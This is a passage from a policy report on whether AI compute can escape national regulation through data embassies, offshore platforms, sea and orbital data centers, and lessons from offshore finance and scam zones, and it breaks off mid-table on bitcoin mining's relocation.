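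**Extended hub.** If the company operated the hub itself under an agreement with Canada, Canada could order it to disclose the logs as both its home state and the guest country. If the company instead rented chips from an American operator whose hub ran under an agreement with the United States, moving to Saudi Arabia would add a second government that could demand the logs. American authorities could demand them from the operator, and Canada could still demand them from the company. The Saudi government could not ordinarily demand the logs under its own law, though it could threaten to end the agreement.

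In a virtual hub, Canada could order either the company or the Saudi provider to disclose the logs if Saudi Arabia had approved Canada and the provider had designated Canadian law. Bird & Bird's *KSA* lists production, disclosure and preservation orders among those a foreign court could issue, and CMS expects Saudi authorities to help enforce them. A Saudi regulator could demand the logs for itself only if it could invoke the clause on harmful processing.

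The provider would also have its own records, such as meter readings and bills for chip time. Saudi law would probably still cover these, because they are not content that the customer stored. They would show roughly how much computing the company had used, which a regulator could compare with a legal threshold, but they would not show what the model could do.

### The problem of the absent regulator

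Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, wrote the critique of data embassies as a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, which published it as the author's own opinion. Yeong's main worry is that a host country could set aside its public law while nobody enforced the foreign law that replaced it. The foreign state might not know that a provider had chosen its law, might never have agreed to enforce it, or might be unable to investigate from thousands of miles away.

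After a data breach, for example, a customer could sue the provider under their contract in the court they had agreed on. But an official investigation requires the power to question staff and examine the machines. A foreign regulator would need the host government's cooperation to do this in Bahrain or Saudi Arabia, and that government might not consider the case its concern.

Yeong also argues that these laws do not solve the problem that attracts many businesses to them. Some countries require companies to keep certain data in the country. That duty falls on the customer in its own country, so a foreign host cannot waive it by promising to apply the customer's law. A duty to test AI models would work the same way if it fell on the developer in its home country.

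As an alternative, Yeong proposes a data corridor between two places, which could be special economic zones in different countries. The two governments would first align their data protection and cybersecurity laws with a neutral international standard. They could limit any special rules to the two zones, much as zones already have their own customs rules. A data center and its customers could then choose either country's law, but not a third country's. The governments would also sign an enforcement agreement covering evidence and witness statements.

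Yeong's example is the joint zone between Johor and Singapore, where the data protection framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could serve as the standard. A breach at a data center in Johor could then fall under Singapore's law, and Malaysian officials would be bound to help collect the evidence. This is a better design than the virtual hub because both governments know their roles before anything goes wrong. For AI training, the two governments would also need a common standard for models. The association has guidance on AI governance, but it is voluntary.

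### Whether oversight disappears or moves

A private or extended hub would mostly move oversight to the guest country. That country would know the hub existed because it would have signed an agreement. It could also negotiate a right to send inspectors, which a foreign government normally lacks. If the guest country had no AI law of its own, however, its inspectors might have no requirements to check.

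Oversight might even increase if the guest country were the United States. In May 2025 EnterpriseAM relayed a Bloomberg report that the hubs could let the US government control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep it from China. Computer Weekly reported that analysts had expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted AI chips. Nvidia then announced a deal to ship 18,000 chips there without waiting for the law. Embassy-like status in the Philippine zone, which the United States requested and the Philippines rejected, would likewise have extended American authority.

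The virtual hub is easier to abuse because the foreign state does not have to agree to anything. The provider designates the law based on where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, so a developer could rent the chips through a subsidiary set up in a country with few AI rules. Bahrain's decree leaves a similar opening, and Bermuda, which now benefits from it, is home to many foreign-owned companies. The parent company's home state could still regulate the parent, but it might have no right to give orders to the provider. The government with that right might have little interest in a model its own residents did not build. Saudi Arabia could prevent much of this by approving only states with working AI regulators, but the published summaries of the draft do not include that condition.

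## Can servers be placed beyond every state's law?

Nobody has yet placed servers beyond every state's law. The most serious attempt was HavenCo, which set up on an old gun platform in the North Sea in 2000. It was meant to be a data haven, a place to store or process data out of reach of other states' laws, including data those states banned. HavenCo found about ten customers, and within three years the family that ruled the platform had taken it over. Later schemes put AI chips on barges and satellites, but ships and satellites also fall under the law of some state, usually the one that registered them.

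### The rise and fall of HavenCo

Sealand is a platform on two concrete legs seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it for antiaircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, who ran a pirate radio station, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 a British court acquitted Bates of firearms offenses because the platform was outside British waters, which then extended three miles. Sealand's supporters have cited the ruling ever since as proof of independence. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2012) reads it more narrowly. The judge held only that Parliament had not applied the firearms law that far out, and had no doubt that Parliament could make laws for British subjects anywhere.

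HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, were programmers who distrusted government control of the internet. Hastings had already run a data haven on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, but Anguilla banned pornography and gambling, and its courts could close a company. Sealand seemed to have almost no law. HavenCo still banned spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. It expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records safe from subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence).

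The founders promised to put the servers in rooms inside one of the legs, fill the rooms with nitrogen so that nobody could enter without breathing gear, and post four guards with heavy machine guns. They forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. The fallback in their business plan was to accept British law and operate as an ordinary British hosting company.

Little of this happened. HavenCo kept visitors out of the leg because there was nothing to see there, and the nitrogen was a myth. The firm that supplied its cable connection to England went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link carried only 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection of the time. Hosting cost roughly ten times as much as on land, and most of the customers were gambling sites.

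HavenCo had also promised the Bates family large payments because it expected to profit quickly. Relations between the company and the family were already poor in May 2002, when a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand. The service would use legally bought DVDs and let only one viewer watch each disc at a time. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey, who had stayed after Hastings left, decided to leave too.

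That November the family took over HavenCo under an agreement to restructure its debts. According to Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, kept some of his computers and ignored a debt of $220,000. Roy's son Michael, who by then ran Sealand, disputes this account and says he also put a lot of work into HavenCo for almost no return. Lackey made the collapse public in 2003 and described the company as effectively nationalized. Its new management later banned copyright infringement, and by 2008 the website was offline.

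### Why HavenCo failed

Earlier scholars mostly described this as a victory for national governments. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, for example, stressed that states could act against HavenCo through the banks and other companies it depended on. Grimmelmann agrees but thinks this is only part of the explanation.

Customers who moved their data to Sealand usually did not move there themselves. If a company does business in New York, a court there can order it to produce its records wherever they are stored, and can jail executives who refuse. To avoid such orders, the company would have had to move its people and its business too, and Sealand had no room for them.

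Payments caused a similar problem. Gambling sites that approached HavenCo wanted to take money from players in a particular country, which required setting up a company there. They then usually rented servers there as well. Lackey concluded afterward that sovereignty was worth little without banks.

HavenCo itself was incorporated in Anguilla and later in Cyprus, and it was registered to do business in England. Its cable ran to England, so Britain could have cut it, although the dot-com crash did more damage to Sealand's connections than any government did. Other countries could also block the platform easily because it had so few connections.

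Many potential customers did not need a haven. The Tibetan government in exile, one of HavenCo's few publicly known clients, later used a hosting company in Arkansas. The United States allows hate speech that much of Europe bans, and many European countries allow online gambling that the United States restricts. A website could therefore choose an ordinary country whose laws suited it, at a fraction of HavenCo's price. An AI developer looking for lighter rules can also choose among ordinary countries.

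Grimmelmann's more original point concerns Sealand rather than other states: HavenCo had no law to protect it from Sealand itself. Sealand's constitution gave the prince the final decision in any legal case, and there were no independent judges, newspapers or political parties to object if he broke a contract. HavenCo had no treaty behind it, as Estonia's data embassy does, and no international tribunal to turn to, as Próspera had in its dispute with Honduras.

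Lackey considered suing abroad but saw that, to win, HavenCo would have to persuade a foreign court to claim authority over Sealand. A court that could make Sealand pay its debts could also make it hand over data, and HavenCo could then no longer sell protection from foreign courts.

Even Sealand's physical safety depended on a state. Its head of security said in 2001 that Britain would never let a foreign power or terrorists seize it, and a British helicopter and firefighting tug came to help when the platform caught fire in 2006.

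Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little." A data haven needs a host that keeps its promises, and courts, officials and a public that expects the government to obey the law make a host keep them. A place with all of those is more or less a state, and other states can bargain with it or threaten it. Grimmelmann's example of a haven that might work is Kinakuta, a sultanate in Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon* that has enough oil to resist foreign pressure and a business reputation to protect. The Gulf states now courting AI companies look much more like Kinakuta than Sealand.

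One failed start-up is weak evidence for a general rule. HavenCo was expensive, badly run and dependent on a supplier that went bankrupt, so it might have failed even under excellent laws. The film episode fits the older explanation at least as well, since the family turned the business away because it feared American and British pressure.

### If the developer only wants secrecy

HavenCo sold a service, so it needed contracts, payments and a good connection for years. A developer that wanted to train a model in secret would need much less. It would have no customers at the site and could pay for everything with money raised elsewhere. It wouldn't need a fast connection, because someone could take the trained model ashore by boat on a drive. Sending a one-terabyte model over HavenCo's satellite link would have taken about two years. A training run might also be over in months, so the developer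 would have to rely on the host only for that long.

This is a gap in the argument if we apply it to AI, but secrecy would also make a developer dependent on its host. A site the size of New Carlisle costs tens of billions of dollars. A host that seized even a small fraction of it would gain far more than the Bates family did, and a developer in hiding could hardly go to court. The host could also demand more money halfway through the run. The developer would also need chip sellers, builders and fuel suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

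A platform at sea is a poor hiding place. HavenCo's founders understood that professional criminals had little use for their service, because it was easier to use a stolen credit card to rent a server from a company that had thousands of servers. Someone hiding a training run might similarly prefer to rent chips under false names in ordinary data centers, at least until the job grew large enough for the operators to ask questions.

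Grimmelmann explains in *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, a summary for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that HavenCo's founders saw Sealand as temporary because they expected encryption eventually to make the location of data irrelevant. Encryption may hide what a cluster is computing, but not that it is using a gigawatt of electricity. A government is better placed than any company to train a frontier model in secret, and it doesn't need a haven because it can do so on its own territory.

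### The BlueSea barge

In October 2023, around the time of President Biden's executive order on AI, a company called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. Each of its barges would carry more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips into international waters, where developers could train models "free from regulatory oversight" under the protection of a private army. Del Complex described each barge as a sovereign nation-state.

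The barge does not exist. Vice's technology site Motherboard traced the project to Sterling Crispin, an artist and programmer. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the pictures were altered photographs of the Estrella del Mar III, a floating power plant built for the Dominican Republic. Several technology outlets had reported the plan as real, and so had a member of a mailing list for people who build computing clusters. Samuel (2023), in *And wearing another hat*, corrected that member by quoting Motherboard's finding that Del Complex was "not a real AI company".

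The artist, Crispin, denied that it was satire. Crispin told Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, that Del Complex was an "alternate reality corporation" with "feet in both worlds", and said elsewhere that it was legally a corporation. Del Complex did advertise a job and collect answers from applicants. The barge could be called a hoax or an art project depending on Crispin's intentions, which remain unclear.

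The engineering did not work either. Data Center Dynamics estimated that the barge would need about 100 megawatts, far more than solar panels on its deck could supply. That figure seems to be for 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Based on the planned Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues described, 10,000 single chips would need about 12 megawatts, but panels covering a soccer field produce only about 1.5 megawatts in full sun. Del Complex later added gas and steam turbines, which would have needed regular fuel deliveries. New Carlisle has the computing power of about eighty such barges.

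### Whose law applies at sea

Suppose someone built the barge anyway. Its legal position would depend on where it was and whether it floated freely.

| Where the chips are | Who has jurisdiction because of the location or registration |
|---|---|
| A barge in port, or a platform within 12 nautical miles of the coast | The coastal state |
| A fixed platform between 12 and 200 nautical miles out | The coastal state, which has exclusive jurisdiction over such structures |
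| A vessel on the high seas | The flag state, where the owner registered it |
| A satellite | The state of registry |

A vessel in international waters is under the law of its flag state. Shipowners often choose a flag for its light rules, and an AI developer could do the same for a barge of servers. This would be ordinary regulatory arbitrage, with the flag state in place of a zone's host country. The flag state could regulate the barge at any time, and other countries could press it to do so.

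A barge with no flag would have less protection than a flagged one, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship of any country to board a vessel it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

Declaring a server barge a state would not put it beyond other states' laws. In 1978 a court in Cologne ruled that Sealand was not a state, because a man-made platform is not territory and its supposed citizens did not live together as a community. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve nautical miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside them. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the coastal state controls artificial islands out to 200 nautical miles, and building one does not create territorial waters.

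Courts had reached similar results earlier. Grimmelmann cites an Italian ruling against the Republic of Rose Island, a platform seven miles off the coast, and an American injunction against Atlantis, Isle of Gold, which its promoters meant to build on a reef off Florida.

As in a zone, laws that follow the company, the product or the chips would still apply.

### Real data centers at sea

Companies are developing floating data centers mostly to save land and time. The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy has nearly finished the basic design for a project that could have two 50-megawatt units, according to Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026). *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) reports concepts of up to 200 megawatts, about a fifth of New Carlisle's IT power.

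A Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK wants to moor its data centers at existing port quays, where the coastal state's law applies in full. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) explains that access, communications and power are still serious problems farther out. Data centers therefore have practical reasons to stay near shore, where they are within reach of the authorities.

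The start-up Panthalassa is the main exception. Its Ocean 3, a 170-foot steel vessel that makes electricity from waves and carries AI chips, was about to go to sea in December 2026. It has no anchor or cable. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the vessel therefore needs no permits. This is probably too broad, because the coastal state has rights over producing energy from the water within 200 nautical miles. Panthalassa might need permission to operate there even without an anchor.

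The vessel also has only about 30 kilowatts of power. The commercial version planned for 2027 would have about 200 kilowatts, and matching New Carlisle would take more than 5,000 such vessels. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel backs $140M wave-powered AI data center startup* reports that Panthalassa wants to use them for inference, which means running finished models. Training a large model would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and these vessels communicate by satellite. Panthalassa is based in Portland, Oregon, so American law covers the company wherever its vessels are.

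### Data centers in orbit

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's request to launch up to one million satellites as data centers. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes the plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centers on land. Deployment could be slow, because SpaceX has to launch only one satellite by November 2033 and a tenth of the total by 2035 (Marcia Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Eight other companies, four of them American, have similar plans.

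A data center in orbit needs no local building permit, but it is still subject to a state's law. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, as the International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains. Article VI also requires states to authorize and supervise their private companies' activities in space. If the United States registers SpaceX's satellites, it can apply its law to them as it can to a data center in Texas.

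JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls this jurisdiction a mirage, because the treaty's drafters were thinking about hardware and left it unclear who governs the data on board. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes that regulators treat an American satellite as American soil for data privacy and export control. Until they do, lawyers can argue about whose law governs a German customer's files on an American satellite. They have less to argue about when an American company trains its own model on its own satellite, since the operator, the developer and the hardware would all be under US law.

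Supervision may not cover AI, because the treaty does not require a state to have any rules on it, and a state's agencies may consider only the matters assigned to them. The FCC, for example, declined to consider the satellites' effects on the environment and astronomy because these were outside its jurisdiction. Inspectors also cannot visit a satellite in orbit to count its chips, so they would have to count them before launch.

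A developer seeking a country that will register its satellites without scrutiny would have a harder time than a shipowner seeking a lenient flag. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch or provides the site. Launching states are also liable for damage the satellite causes, which gives a small country good reason to be careful. A launch from US soil also needs a US license, whichever country registers the satellite.

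## How did offshore finance escape oversight, and what brought it back?

Offshore finance escaped oversight because people could put their money under another country's law while they stayed at home, and their own tax office could not see it. When governments pressed havens in 2009 to share bank information on request, some of the money moved to havens that had signed fewer agreements. Evasion fell much further after banks began reporting foreign customers automatically in the second half of the 2010s. The United States had started this reporting by threatening to withhold part of the American income of any bank that refused.

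### How an offshore center works

An offshore center registers companies and holds accounts for people who live and do business elsewhere. For example, a surgeon in Lyon might set up a company in Panama and use it to open an account at a Swiss bank, which buys American shares. The company may be only an entry in a register. France taxes its residents on their worldwide income, so the surgeon owes French tax on the dividends. But unless the bank reports them, the French tax office depends on the surgeon to declare them.

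*Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023), from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates that around 90 percent of offshore wealth went undeclared before the 2010s. Economists can estimate the total because hidden holdings leave a gap in national statistics. If a French surgeon holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them, but French statisticians do not know about them and Swiss ones rightly leave them out. Worldwide, recorded liabilities therefore exceed recorded assets. From this gap, the report puts offshore household wealth at $12 trillion in 2022, about 12 percent of world GDP.

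Companies use a similar separation to cut their tax. A multinational can assign its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. Multinationals shifted about $1 trillion of profit to havens in 2022 by the same study's estimate, much of it legally. An AI developer could do this with the rights to a model and lower its tax bill without moving its chips.

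### Financial free zones with real regulators

Some financial zones attract business with predictable courts and a credible regulator instead of secrecy. Examples include the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, which opened in 2015 and applies English common law directly. In each, banks and funds need a license from the zone's regulator, which can inspect and fine them.

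In 2019 the Dubai zone's regulator fined two companies in the Abraaj Group, a private equity firm that had collapsed the year before, a total of $315 million. Most of this fell on a company registered in the Cayman Islands, which the regulator could fine because it had managed funds from the Dubai zone without authorization. The fines came late, as both companies were already in liquidation, but the regulator was not acting as a secrecy haven would.

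Good regulation in one zone does not prevent abuse in the zones around it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, counted 39 company registries in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, most of them in free zones. Someone who wanted to avoid the checks at one registry could try another.

### Where the money went after 2009

In April 2009 the G20 governments told each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third of these treaties were with other havens and did not help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

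The treaties were also weak because a tax office could ask only about a named person it already had good grounds to suspect. The United States made only 894 requests under its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested whether the treaties led depositors to bring their money home. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential quarterly data on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' country, from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could, for example, compare how French deposits in Switzerland changed after a French-Swiss treaty with how deposits that no treaty covered changed over the same period. The method accounted for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for shocks that affected all of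 them, such as the financial crisis.

A treaty cut the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Companies that weren't evading tax owned many of these deposits, so the tax evaders' deposits must have fallen by more than that. If evaders owned half the money, as the economists thought likely, their deposits fell by about 22 percent.

Most of the deposits that moved seem to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it, and had no effect on their deposits in havens that did. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. Total deposits across all havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

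The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence that treaties reduced deposits. Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the shift when they also controlled for events specific to each haven in each year. But total deposits held steady, which makes large repatriations unlikely, and the owners of Swiss accounts did not declare more of their interest after a treaty.

### How the United States made foreign banks report

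Foreign banks need dollars, and most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States. In 2012 American prosecutors charged Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank, with helping Americans evade tax. Wegelin had no American office, but it handled its dollar payments through an account at a bank in Connecticut, and the authorities seized $16 million from that account. Wegelin pleaded guilty in 2013 and closed.

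The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, made this dependence the basis of a general rule. A foreign bank had to identify its American customers and report their accounts every year. If it refused, 30 percent of certain US payments to it, chiefly interest and dividends, would go to the US Treasury. A bank that received $100 million a year in such payments could lose $30 million, even if few of its customers were American.

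The American firm sending the money had to withhold the 30 percent, and it owed the tax itself if it failed to, so American officials could enforce the law without entering a foreign bank. Many foreign banks still could not comply without breaking their own countries' secrecy laws, so their governments negotiated agreements with the United States and changed those laws. Withholding began in July 2014, and the threat of it was enough to get almost every financial institution to agree to report.

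### Automatic exchange between other countries

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, a bank identifies customers who live abroad and sends their balances and income to its own tax office. Once a year, that office passes the data to the country where each customer lives, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories now take part, including all the large offshore centers except the United States.

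More deposits moved elsewhere as countries adopted the Common Reporting Standard. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) tracks deposits that residents of EU and OECD countries held abroad between late 2014 and late 2017. After havens passed laws to implement the standard, deposits there fell by about 12 percent relative to those in other countries. Deposits in the United States rose by about 11 percent once the standard took effect. The havens lost roughly $45 billion and the United States gained $55 billion to $60 billion, depending on the version of the paper. The data do not identify the owners, so some of the American increase may have had other causes.

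Data from Denmark, which cover individuals as well as totals, are more encouraging. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year to Danish tax records. To measure how much money came home, they compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with transfers from other people's accounts there. The new reporting should affect only transfers from Danes' own accounts, and these rose sharply.

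One estimate is that Danes brought home about 40 percent of the wealth they would otherwise have hidden, and began declaring another 20 percent. A random audit experiment suggested that the tax office could now detect a further 10 percent. Together these closed about 70 percent of the gap, with a plausible range of 56 to 95 percent. The estimate covers accounts in people's own names, and there is less evidence on accounts held through companies.

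Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that 27 percent of offshore wealth worldwide was untaxed in 2022, down from about 90 percent. That estimate relies on the Danish results and may be too low for countries with weaker tax offices. Many poorer countries do not receive the reports at all. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that automatic exchange misses 37 percent of the offshore wealth of people in sub-Saharan Africa and 48 percent in the Middle East and North Africa.

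The remaining gaps have much to do with who files the report. Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show that it did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, because the rules let it leave reporting to small funds and trust companies. Customers controlled some of these, so they were in effect reporting on themselves. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) recommends making banks report every account they hold, since banks have more to lose from a scandal. It also cites research in which strict enforcement by havens increased repatriation by up to 73 percent, while weak enforcement had no effect.

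Some owners bought assets the standard did not cover. About 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate. Governments plan to start exchanging information on crypto-assets and real estate in 2028, though far fewer have signed up for the real estate exchange.

The United States still does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some countries limited information under FATCA, but its banks do not have to report who owns or controls a company that holds an account. As a result, the United States, which did the most to end bank secrecy abroad, has become a good place to hide money from other governments.

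### How FATF listing works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews countries' laws and how well officials enforce them. It puts a country with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" with a plan of reforms to complete. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks its members to take measures against them. FATF cannot fine a country, but banks elsewhere check payments to a listed country more closely, charge more or stop dealing with it.

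*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force puts a country on its grey list. The task force added the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had tightened its supervision and company ownership rules.

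Pressure from banks has also closed a haven's main business. In the 1990s, the Pacific island of Nauru licensed about 400 banks that existed only on paper. Several large international banks stopped handling dollar transfers involving Nauru in late 1999, and FATF blacklisted the island in 2000. Nauru abolished the paper banks and came off the list in 2005.

A government that has already lost most of its international business has less to fear from blacklisting. Myanmar has been on the Financial Action Task Force's black list since October 2022, and its scam industry kept growing.

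### The global minimum tax and its exemptions

The 15 percent minimum tax that the Emirates and Oman apply to large multinationals comes from a 2021 agreement among more than 140 countries and territories. The tax applies to a company's profits in each country separately. If a haven charges 5 percent, it can collect the other 10 through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the difference, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can. A haven therefore gains nothing by refusing to collect the tax.

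More than 65 countries have begun to apply the OECD's global minimum tax agreement (CBA Newsroom, *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*, 2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026). Low-tax countries have found that they profit from the agreement. Ireland expects €5 billion next year from the 15 percent rate (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, but Speck (*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026) asks whether havens will now compete through tax incentives and lighter regulation instead.

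In January 2026, American companies won an exemption that stops foreign governments from using the two fallback rules against groups with a US parent, as described in Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026). These groups still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they operate. A host without such a tax can therefore once again offer an American AI company a very low rate, although the United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits.

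Another exemption particularly suits data centers because it lets a company exclude profit based on its payroll and physical assets in a country, initially 10 percent of the payroll and 8 percent of the assets' value. At the initial asset rate, a data center with $10 billion of buildings and chips could exempt $800 million of annual profit from the minimum tax. The asset rate falls to 5 percent over a decade, which would still exempt $500 million if the assets kept their value. A zone's tax holiday may therefore save a data center more than one would expect from the 15 percent minimum rate.

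Alstadsæter and colleagues estimated in 2023 that exemptions had roughly halved what the minimum tax would raise. They also warned that the exemption for physical assets encourages companies to move real production to low-tax countries, whereas earlier havens had mostly attracted paperwork.

### Smuggling through free zones

Zones for goods have a different weakness, because customs officers mainly look for unpaid duty and so often don't inspect duty-free goods. FATF's 2010 report *Money Laundering Vulnerabilities of Free Trade Zones* found weak inspections, poor records of the companies inside the zones and little coordination between zone managers and customs. A trader could repack and relabel a shipment in a zone, then send it on with papers that hid its origin.

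Traders can launder money in a zone by lying about prices. For example, a company ships phones worth $200,000 and bills a partner abroad for $1 million. The partner pays with the proceeds of crime, and the extra $800,000 now looks like income from trade. Officers will not notice the false price unless they open the container.

The OECD and the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, compared the number of zones in each economy with customs seizures of counterfeits in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones* (2018). On average, each additional zone was associated with a 5.9 percent rise in the value of counterfeit exports. The zones may not have caused the rise, since busy trading hubs may attract both zones and counterfeiters. In 2019 the OECD recommended that governments give customs officers the power to enter zones and that they require firms there to keep detailed records of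 their goods. Restricted AI chips are small and valuable, so the same advice would apply to them.

### Scam compounds in Laos and Myanmar

The Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in northern Laos is a much worse case. The Chinese businessman Zhao Wei has run it since 2007 under a 99-year lease, and the Lao government owns a fifth of the project. In 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Zhao's network for trafficking drugs and people and for laundering money, much of it through the zone's casino. Online scam operations later moved in and held some of their workers by force.

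Local officials told Radio Free Asia that they had trouble entering the zone. But when China pressed for action in August 2024, Laos ordered the scammers out, and Lao and Chinese police detained about 770 people. Laos could evidently police at least part of the zone but had mostly chosen not to.

Myanmar's government often could not oversee such zones. Shwe Kokko, on the Thai border, is in territory controlled by an armed group that shares in the profits. Its developer advertised a $15 billion city and called it a special economic zone, although the government had approved only a small group of villas. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar to work in online scams.

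Neighbors and suppliers had some leverage. Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to five border areas in February 2025, and armed groups released about 7,000 workers in the following weeks. Many scam compounds kept operating on generators and satellite internet. In October, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centers.

A diesel generator can run a building full of phones and laptops, but not a frontier training site. The site's owners would also be reluctant to rely on a militia to protect tens of billions of dollars of chips. The Lao zone is the more relevant warning, because a stable government there tolerated crime in a project it partly owned.

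### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

A depositor can move money to another haven in a day. Moving a data center takes months at least, and the new site needs power and buildings before the chips can run. A developer is therefore less likely than a depositor to leave each time a host signs an agreement. Displacement is more likely before construction, when the developer chooses a site, or when a company that rents its chips decides where to do its next training run.

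Offshore banks depend on a few firms that clear dollars, and data centers depend on a few that supply advanced chips. Governments can regulate these firms, so US chip licensing puts pressure on data centers much as control of dollar clearing does on banks. The pressure on banks lasts longer because they need dollar clearing every day, while a chip keeps working after its supplier cuts off the buyer. A government that licenses chips has the most influence before delivery and when the data center needs repairs or newer models.

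Automatic reporting would also be less informative for AI regulators than for tax offices. A bank balance is most of what a tax office needs to know, but a count of chip-hours could only show a developer's home government that a large training run had taken place abroad, and an investigation would have to start from there. The Isle of Man records suggest that the report should come from the data center's operator rather than a subsidiary the developer controls.

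The American exception would matter even more for AI. Deposits moved to the United States after it stayed out of the reporting standard, but many of the largest AI data centers are already there. If the United States also stayed out of a similar standard for compute, developers could avoid the standard without going to a zone.

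## What happened when governments drove out crypto mining?

When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, most of the machines there seem to have stopped within weeks. Many were restarted abroad, mainly in the United States and Kazakhstan, and worldwide mining had almost recovered by December. Others kept running secretly in China. Kazakhstan soon ran short of power and began closing mines too. The ban is the closest thing to a test of where computing moves when a large country bans it, although mining machines are much easier to move and hide than a frontier training site.

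Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second. A correct guess lets the miner add a block of transactions to a shared ledger and earn new bitcoin. The industry measures its computing power, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

### Where the machines went

China's cabinet turned against mining in May 2021, and in June the province of Qinghai ordered its crypto mines to close, according to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*. The table shows each country's share of the world's hashrate. The first three columns come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center whose map has data only up to January 2022. The last column comes from Luxor, which sells services to miners and uses a different method.

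| | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021, just after | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | about 0.2% |

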